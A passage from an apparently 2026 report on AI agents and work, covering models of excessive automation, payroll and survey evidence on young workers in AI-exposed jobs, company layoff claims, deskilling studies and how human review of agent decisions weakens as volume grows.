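The example assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of their own sector. This is unrealistic for any narrow industry, since call-centre staff, for example, don't buy call-centre services. If workers spent 2 per cent of their income on their own sector's products, the gap would shrink to about 1.3 percentage points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in all the others. This is reasonable, but it changes the conclusion. If the damage falls mostly on other industries, the firms in one industry would gain little by agreeing to replace fewer workers, and the tax would have to cover much of the economy.

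The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Dropping this assumption makes little difference. If owners spent 30 per cent of their profits there, firms in the example would still automate about 65 per cent of tasks. The authors think owners actually spend a small share there, because rich people already have the ordinary goods they want and put extra money into luxuries or savings. Firms that make ordinary goods, such as cheap shoes, can't quickly switch to luxuries such as yachts.

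When owners save more, however, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and spend the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that if interest rates can fall freely, total demand recovers and no corrective tax is needed. They argue that the problem is real if rates are already near zero, or if laid-off workers can't borrow to get by until they find new work. In an article carried by Finviz, the critic MacDonell argues that the United States is far from the near-zero case, because the Federal Reserve still has room to cut rates.

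MacDonell was responding to a scenario from Citrini Research, which the paper cites, in which layoffs and falling spending feed each other with no natural brake. Responding to the same scenario in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that prices are the brake, since people buy more when prices fall. Prices do fall in the basic layoff model, but each firm produces a fixed amount, so it earns less for the same goods. This is a weakness of the model, because it rules out the growth in sales that can protect jobs when a service gets cheaper, and it ignores what shoppers gain from lower prices.

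Computing costs might also slow automation. According to GeekWire, economists at the trading firm Citadel Securities argue that a rush to automate would drive up the price of computing until people became cheaper than AI again. In the example, raising the cost of AI from 0.3 to 0.5 would cut automation from 66.5 to 46.5 per cent. But it would also cut the share that is best for the firms as a group from 35 to 15 per cent, so the gap would stay at 31.5 percentage points.

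The most important assumption is probably that laid-off workers don't fully recover their income. The model includes new tasks for people only through η, the share of lost wages that workers recover. If new jobs paid better than the old ones, η would be above 1 and firms would automate too little. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, though he also expects a hard adjustment, according to Fortune (2026). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers laid off in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. This supports a value of η below 1, but doesn't show how far below 1 it will be for AI.

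*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models a whole economy in which prices and interest rates adjust and households can own shares in the gains from automation. Automation lowers total consumption if it mostly hits low-skilled workers, makes retraining harder, wears out old equipment quickly and benefits a few owners. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes. This is weak evidence about the present because Bayraktar chose several key values to build scenarios, but it suggests that the harm is far from inevitable.

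### When firms could escape by acting together

The closest published challenge, *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), also assumes that layoffs reduce demand but changes how firms pay for labour. It treats a team of specialists as a fixed cost, which a law office or design studio pays however many clients it has, whereas the firm pays for AI only when it uses it. A firm with a team keeps more of each dollar of sales than one that relies on AI, so the team is worthwhile if the market is large enough.

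In an invented example, a design studio's team costs $98,000 in payroll but lets the studio keep ten cents more of each dollar of sales. If other local firms keep their teams, the studio sells $1 million of work and its team brings in an extra $100,000, so the studio keeps it. If the others automate and the studio's sales fall to $950,000, the team brings in only $95,000 and the studio lets it go. Both situations can last, but each firm earns more when all of them keep their teams.

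Firms' expectations therefore matter in a way they don't for Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. With the same number of surviving teams, firms may rebuild if they expect demand to recover, or automate if they expect it to shrink. Banerjee and Wang propose that firms that automate pay firms that keep their teams. The payments could end once the lost teams were rebuilt. They also find that local ownership can make the bad outcome possible in more cases, because fees for AI leave the region regardless of who owns the firms.

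The two papers disagree mainly about whether it is profitable for a firm to keep its workers when all its competitors keep theirs. Keeping an architect is plausibly profitable if clients pay extra for her judgement, but this is less plausible for someone who processes routine invoices, so each model could be right about different jobs.

### Other reasons for too much automation

Firms can automate too much even without competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas contrast their layoff model with *Inefficient Automation* (2025) by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in which laid-off workers can't borrow while they move to new work. Such a worker might have to sell her car or abandon a training course. Her employer ignores this hardship, so it automates too much. In that theory, the reason to slow automation is to protect workers, whereas in the layoff model slowing it would raise profits even if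 nobody cared about workers. When interest rates have plenty of room to fall, however, the layoff model also depends on workers being unable to borrow.

Acemoglu and Restrepo raise a different concern, about "so-so" technologies, which replace people while saving little money. In a 2020 paper they argued that AI development may be biased towards such tools. This too can happen without competition, but competition can make it worse. If AI costs 0.8 in the example, it saves only 0.2, less than the 0.35 in lost sales. The firms would jointly prefer not to automate, but each automates 16.5 per cent of its tasks, and all of them are less profitable than they would be without the technology.

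The same two economists add in a 2026 paper that firms may target jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. For example, a dock worker might earn $40 an hour but only $25 in another job. A machine that costs $35 an hour would save the firm $5, but the economy would spend $35 to free up labour worth $25.

### What the trap would look like in the data

According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the telltale sign of the trap they describe would be falling profits in industries that are replacing large numbers of workers with AI. Standard models predict that cheaper production raises profits, so a fall would be hard to explain without something like this trap. The researchers expect this pattern in industries with many competitors rather than among dominant technology companies. They suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where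 regulators already collect unusually good data.

Falling profits alone would not be enough evidence that firms had replaced too many workers, since a firm might have overspent on AI or laid people off because business was already bad. Customer support is also a poor test, because call-centre companies sell to other businesses, and their own layoffs would barely affect their sales. Shops, restaurants and hairdressers in towns where many people have lost jobs to AI would be a better test. Researchers would need to show that sales fell because of the layoffs, and that the spending didn't just move elsewhere. If Banerjee and Wang are right, similar towns might also split into two groups, one where most firms keep their teams and one where most cut them.

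Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a weakness in how competitive markets handle automation. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce the pattern they describe.

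## What employment records show so far

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from American payroll records. They show no economy-wide surge in job losses, but a growing employment shortfall among young workers in occupations where AI could do most of the work. Researchers disagree about how much of that shortfall AI caused, and very little of the evidence is about AI agents specifically.

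### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They followed one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. About 30 per cent of the records had no job title, so the researchers filled the gaps from the same worker's other records where they could.

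They then ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is being used for. Their main measure uses the model GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts as exposed if a language model could roughly halve the time it takes. They split the occupations into five groups by exposure. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and home health aides are near the bottom. A second measure uses the share of conversations with Claude that relate to an occupation's tasks.

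Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent, so the researchers see no sign of widespread displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. The study's headline figure of 19 per cent is the difference of 21 divided by 110.

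About half of this shortfall therefore comes from growth in less exposed occupations. If care agencies hired many young people for reasons unrelated to AI, the shortfall would grow even without any change in hiring at banks or software companies. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows that the number of young home health aides has grown, while the numbers of young software developers and customer service representatives have fallen sharply.

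Older workers have no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent, in line with less exposed occupations. The dashboard shows only faint signs of a similar gap up to age 34. Young workers in exposed occupations made up only about 4 per cent of the sample in 2022, so their shortfall amounts to just under 1 per cent of its jobs and is easy to miss in the totals.

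The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. People leave the 22-to-25 group every year by turning 26, so a firm that stops recruiting graduates will have almost no one that age after four years, even if it dismisses nobody. After 2022, hiring rates for young workers in exposed occupations fell behind those in other occupations. Departures became less common in both groups, and the drop was at least as large in exposed occupations, whereas mass layoffs would have made departures more common. This fits the theory that junior jobs are lost first.

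Layoffs may matter more in California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks job losses there through unemployment insurance claims. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. Claims are a poor guide to hiring, though, because graduates who have never had a job usually aren't eligible to file one.

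Firms seem to have changed how many young people they employ rather than how much they pay them. Base pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The study's most direct evidence about AI comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, which separates conversations in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user works on it with the model. In occupations where users handed over tasks more often, young people's employment fell further, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in that kind of use. Working on tasks with the model had no clear link with young people's employment and a small positive link with that of workers over 40.

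Chat records are an imperfect guide to how people work with AI. The investment firm Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) cites research in which general tasks such as editing and programming were overrepresented in chat logs compared with worker surveys.

### Why the headline number changed

The study's headline figure was 13 per cent in August 2025, 16 per cent that November and 19 per cent in August 2026. The first two figures come from a different method than the third, so the three don't establish a steady trend.

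The earlier versions, including the one from November by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), compared groups of workers inside the same firm. If a bank lost a big client and cut recruitment by a fifth in every department, that method would exclude the cut and count only any further drop in exposed jobs. The new figure simply compares 89 with 110. Measured that way, the shortfall rose from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent.

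Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the simple comparison because it needs no modelling choices. But the older method also now supports their case less strongly. For the 2026 version, they improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles. Under the August 2025 rules for which firms to include, the decline in the most exposed fifth is now about 5 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). In the next fifth it is about 12 per cent and statistically significant. Under looser rules, both declines are significant, at about 7 and 11 per cent.

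Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen disclose all of this, and in their plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they accept that it raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern is due to AI. The new measure is easier to understand than the old one, but it no longer accounts for other problems at a firm. The case that AI is responsible therefore depends on further tests.

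### Did AI cause the gap?

The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. To test rival explanations, they compared young people's employment in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, then adjusted for other differences between those occupations. This table covers November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjustment | Gap between most and least exposed fifths (percentage points) |
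|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher borrowing costs are an obvious possible explanation for the gap. However, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for that sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. This evidence weakens the interest-rate explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work. The scores also combine workers of all ages, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*.

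The gap affecting young workers extends well beyond the technology industry. It is essentially the same without computer occupations, and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Technology companies did cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and a 2022 change in US tax rules made software development less attractive, but these probably don't explain most of the gap.

Timing is a harder problem because exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and waiters couldn't. Their position relative to the least exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has fallen by about 30 since. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was roughly complete by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. A return to normal should have stopped there, so something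 else must have caused the later fall.

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms and found that the decline became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier drop. The later start makes AI a more plausible cause, since companies rarely reorganise recruitment within weeks of a product launch.

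Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree weakens the result most, halving the gap from 18 to 9 points. Adding the other two adjustments leaves a gap that chance could explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the smaller figure is closer to the truth if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, so they treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also found a gap in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, which problems specific to graduates can't explain.

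Researchers still disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and fewer junior hires. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records and found that the link became stronger once they allowed for remote work. The difference therefore probably lies in the data, and nobody has yet shown which dataset is closer to the truth.

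The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms founded after 2021. A young programmer who joins a new start-up is therefore not counted, although she has a job. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was about 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 in the ADP payroll records.

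Most of this disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, and some of it reflects changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly match, at 21 and 23 points, which is reassuring because these industries employ many of the people whose work consists of text and code. The 19 per cent figure is still a poor estimate for the whole country.

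### Studies that find little or no effect

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records to see how workers' pay and hours changed after they started using chatbots.

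Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time. If chatbot users' pay rises by 5 per cent and similar non-users' pay also rises by 5 per cent, the estimated effect is zero. Their estimates for both earnings and hours were almost exactly zero. They rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release, and they found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily.

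Work still changed. About 17 per cent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. These new tasks are an early case of the reinstatement effect. Most users (85 per cent) said they used the time they saved for other parts of their job.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young Danes in exposed occupations, much like the American pattern. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. This weakens the case that AI is the cause, because we would expect the firms that use it most to cut hiring most.

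However, the Danish records stop in December 2024. In comparisons within firms, the American decline first became significant that year, and AI has improved greatly since. The study is good evidence that early chatbots did not put many Danes out of work, but much weaker evidence about AI's effect on jobs in 2026.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a monthly government survey to examine unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026. Their unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change these results.

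This is compatible with the payroll study. If a law graduate can't find work as a paralegal, an exposed occupation, and takes a warehouse job instead, the payroll records would show one fewer young paralegal, but the survey would show her as employed. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore evidence against mass joblessness among graduates, but it doesn't show much about whether they find the work they trained for.

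The Budget Lab at Yale measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing across the whole labour market. If AI were replacing office staff in large numbers, the share of people in office jobs should shrink unusually quickly. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that this had not happened 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An update in early 2026 reached the same conclusion. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* adds that people from jobs exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer than before. This method would detect a large upheaval but could easily miss a shortfall of less than 1 per cent of jobs.

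Executives also report little change so far. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent and raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Executives know their own plans better than outside researchers do, but they may not notice small changes, such as a few unfilled junior posts in a distant office.

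### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer has bought it. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) finds slower job growth in exposed occupations, but a different pattern when the comparison is by actual adoption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare adopters with other firms, because ADP removes company names. As the closest substitute, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. The decline among the most exposed young workers was sharpest in the states with the heaviest use, at about 19 per cent, though those states differ from the others in many ways.

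*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, compares firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. It uses the career histories of about 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Junior employment fell because adopters slowed their hiring rather than because more workers left.

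This is the opposite of the Danish result, possibly because the two studies measure different kinds of adoption. A company that hires a specialist to rebuild its systems around AI is doing much more than one that lets its accountants use ChatGPT. But Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture the use of general tools such as chatbots, so many of the companies counted as non-adopters may have been using AI too.

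Adopters also differed from other firms before they adopted AI. Firms that advertised for AI specialists in 2023 were probably more technical than average, and many technical firms had recruited too many graduates in 2021, so they might have cut junior hiring even without AI. Difference-in-differences accounts for permanent differences, such as one firm always having more juniors than another, but it gives the wrong answer if the firms' hiring was already following different trends. A firm that expects to adopt AI next year may also stop hiring now, which makes the "before" period misleading.

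Comparisons between firms can miss losses as well. In an invented example, an adopter and its rival each have 100 junior staff. The adopter cuts five jobs and wins some of the rival's customers, so the rival cuts five too. Ten jobs have gone, but the comparison shows no effect. This could in principle explain why young Danes lost ground at both kinds of workplace, though the losses at each would have to be almost equal.

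### How much could be due to agents?

Almost none of these studies is about agents. The main exposure scores measure what a language model could help with, the Danish surveys covered chatbots, and Yotzov and colleagues asked about AI in general. The closest evidence is the link between falling employment and conversations in which people hand whole tasks to Claude, since agents are also meant to take on whole tasks. But the early usage data came from an ordinary chat product, so much of that delegation involved simple requests, such as writing an email.

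The timing also limits how much of the shortfall among young workers agents could have caused. The shortfall had already reached 15 per cent in July 2025, when agents were still new to most businesses. Agents could have caused more of the later rise to 19 per cent, and employers may be leaving junior posts empty because they expect agents to fill them soon. Finding out would require records of which firms use agents and for which tasks.

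The gap did not suddenly widen as agents spread. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in July 2026 total employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed grew 1.1 per cent. If agents were replacing people on a large scale by then, they were not doing so fast enough to reduce total employment in the highly exposed occupations.

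### Companies that say agents replaced their staff

Companies' most specific claims about agents concern customer service. In September 2025, Marc Benioff of Salesforce said on a podcast that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because its agents now handled much of the work. Support work suits agents well because customers send text and many of their questions repeat.

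But Salesforce sells those agents, so its claims about how many people they replaced also promote its product. The company said it had moved some of the support workers to other roles, so a fall of 4,000 in one department doesn't mean that 4,000 people are out of work. There are still 4,000 fewer support jobs for future applicants.

Klarna, the payments company whose AI agents supposedly did the work of 700 people, later changed course in part. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. It began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept its AI agents, though, and remained a much smaller employer than before. Its staff had fallen from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later. Much of that reduction came from not replacing people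 who left, which is how the payroll study suggests most of the adjustment happens.

The Klarna case also shows why the date of a claim matters. Someone who studied Klarna only in early 2024 would have concluded that the replacement had worked, because a company can count the salaries it saves in the first month, while angry customers may take a year to leave.

Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, announced a bigger cut in February 2026. It would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees, and Dorsey said AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do the work. The share price jumped. But Block had roughly tripled its staff between 2019 and 2022, so it might have needed to shrink anyway. Dorsey's explanation covered almost every kind of job in the company, which makes it much harder to check than Benioff's claim about support.

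### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71 per cent more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28 per cent, to AI, according to the Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of all announced cuts and 160 per cent more than a year earlier.

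Yet employers announced 41 per cent fewer cuts overall in those eleven months than in the same months of 2025, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). A large wave of extra layoffs caused by AI would probably have raised the total. It seems more likely that employers now attribute to AI some cuts they would once have explained differently, though AI's real effect may also have grown while other causes of layoffs faded.

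The monthly figures vary too much to track a steady change in technology. The November count was more than 16 times October's, so AI's share of announced cuts rose from under 3 per cent to 28 per cent in a month. A few large announcements can produce such a jump. Some of the plans are also long-term, such as Procter & Gamble's recently announced plan to use automation to cut its supply chain staff by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

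Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says it is new for consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, to cite AI as a reason for job cuts. This matters because those companies have less to gain from looking good at AI than firms that sell it. They can still benefit, though, because "we are replacing people with AI" sounds better to shareholders than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down". Critics call this "AI washing".

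Layoff counts can also understate AI's role. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs in the months from October 2025, during a big push into AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Fortune. Companies that fear bad publicity or a union dispute may prefer not to mention AI. Employers also don't announce that they are hiring fewer graduates, so layoff counts leave out the main change in the payroll records.

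The AI total is also small compared with the well over a million people whom employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Asking employers for details would make the counts more useful. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the data company Lightcast that a layoff plan should name the work AI changes. For example, an insurer that said an agent now settles small windscreen claims could later show how many claims the agent settled, how many customers complained and whether the insurer had hired contractors to fix the agent's mistakes.

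### Growth, productivity and labour's share of income

Large-scale replacement of workers would eventually show up in national statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, but that employers added only 29,000 jobs in September. One might expect fast growth with so few new jobs if agents were doing the extra work. The article also mentions tentative evidence from Anthropic that hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds has slowed in occupations exposed to AI.

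Productivity figures don't support that explanation very well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour outside farming rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the past two years. If agents had taken over a lot of work, output per hour should have risen faster, because the same goods and services would need fewer human hours. Much of the growth came from investment in AI, such as building data centres, which raises output whether or not agents replace anyone. Unemployment was only 4.1 per cent in October, so most of the people employers didn't hire were not counted as unemployed.

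Labour's share of income gives more reason for concern. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Under the task model, labour's share falls when machines take over tasks faster than people gain new ones.

But labour's share of gross domestic income has been falling on and off for decades, and it can drop without any automation. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages, which rises when companies buy billions of dollars' worth of chips that soon become obsolete. It also includes profits, so a boom at a few technology companies lowers labour's share even if every other firm keeps all its staff. To link the fall to agents, researchers would have to show that labour's share fell most in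 the industries that handed the most work to agents.

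## How people lose skills, oversight and influence when agents do the work

Payroll records count jobs, so they don't show changes in what people can do, decide and contribute. A programmer who hands her coding to an agent still draws a salary, but she may stop learning. Her manager may approve hundreds of the agent's decisions without time to read them. The records also leave out volunteers whose free software the agent uses.

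### Finishing the task without learning from it

The best evidence that AI can get in the way of learning comes from an experiment with 52 programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked them to complete two short tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution, and the others worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

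The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper's point totals give a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

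The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
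| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. They took only a few minutes longer than people who let the assistant do everything. However, the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

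It may also be hard to get people to use AI in the ways that help them learn. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because writing a question takes some thought and an agent needs fewer questions. They didn't test this. They also gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group remembered later.

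### Do experienced people lose skills they already have?

A study of Polish doctors suggests that people might lose skills when AI does part of their work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four clinics that introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

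The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

But the clinics had also become much busier. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors might also have found fewer adenomas because they were rushed or because the mix of patients had changed. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, no better than before they had it. Either the software only partly made up for their lost attention, or something else was lowering detection in all the examinations.

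A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used similar AI software, while they used it and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software. Their rate afterwards, 36.3 per cent, was not significantly different from their original rate.

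Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any lapse in attention may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easier to overlook. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills in only one study, the Polish one.

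In both countries the doctor still did the whole examination, so she kept practising. When an agent takes over an entire task, its user gets no practice, but nobody in these studies worked that way.

### Fewer computing students

A profession can also lose skills when fewer people enter it. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights* reports that US computing enrolment in spring 2026 was 8.4 per cent lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2 per cent lower at two-year ones. By the autumn, undergraduate computing enrolment was down more than 12 per cent on the year, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6 per cent.

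AI is probably one reason computing enrolment is falling, especially now that employers are hiring fewer young programmers. But when enrolment fell the year before, a National Student Clearinghouse researcher also pointed to a drop in international students, according to KQED. The Clearinghouse found that students in autumn 2025 were moving to applied, data-focused and health-related courses rather than abandoning science and technology. A data science graduate may still be able to check an agent's code.

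Any shortage of experts will take a long time to appear. Someone who starts a degree in 2026 will graduate around 2030, and may need another ten years to become the engineer colleagues call when nobody understands what went wrong. In 2026, companies that rely on agents can still draw on people who learned to program without agents.

### When checking becomes a formality

Companies often promise that a person will review what their agents decide, but agents are useful largely because they work without waiting for people. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert's *Reckoning with AI Agents* reports that participants in an Oxford symposium thought strictly requiring a human to stay in the loop often defeats the purpose of using an agent.

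This example uses invented numbers to show what happens to one reviewer at an insurance company as its agent handles more claims. She works 480 minutes a day. A careful check takes her six minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, so she can check 80 claims a day. The agent becomes more accurate as it handles more claims.

| Claims decided per day | Agent's error rate | Errors made | Share of claims checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
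|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 4 | 100% | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 800 | 1% | 8 | 10% | 0.64 | 7.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.2% | 16 | 1% | 0.13 | 15.9 |

The agent becomes 25 times more accurate, yet about 20 times as many errors get past the reviewer. Each customer is still better off, because the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But almost none of that improvement comes from the reviewer, who catches 80 per cent of the agent's errors at first and less than 1 per cent by the end. If the company requires her to approve every claim, she has 3.6 seconds for each.

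Her 80 careful checks could still be valuable as a warning system. If a software update pushed the error rate back up to 5 per cent, she would catch about three errors a day instead of one every eight days, and the company would soon know something was wrong. But she would probably miss a problem that shows up only across many claims, such as slower payments to one neighbourhood.

### The rising price of attention

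The warning system works only if the reviewer stays attentive, which is harder after a week of finding nothing. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school studied what it would cost to motivate her. They found that careful human review becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, and they call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simple version of the problem uses three quantities. Let c be the cost to the reviewer of a careful check compared with a quick glance, p the agent's error rate, and q the share of errors that a careful check catches. Suppose the company pays her a bonus, b, for every claim that turns out to have been decided correctly. A careful check raises her chance of earning the bonus by p × q, so it is worth her effort only if

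b ≥ c/(pq)

If c is $1 and q is 0.8, the bonus must be at least $25 when the agent makes errors on 5 per cent of claims, $125 at 1 per cent and $625 at 0.2 per cent. The company would have to pay this on almost every claim, because almost every claim is correct whether or not she checks it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers careful grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

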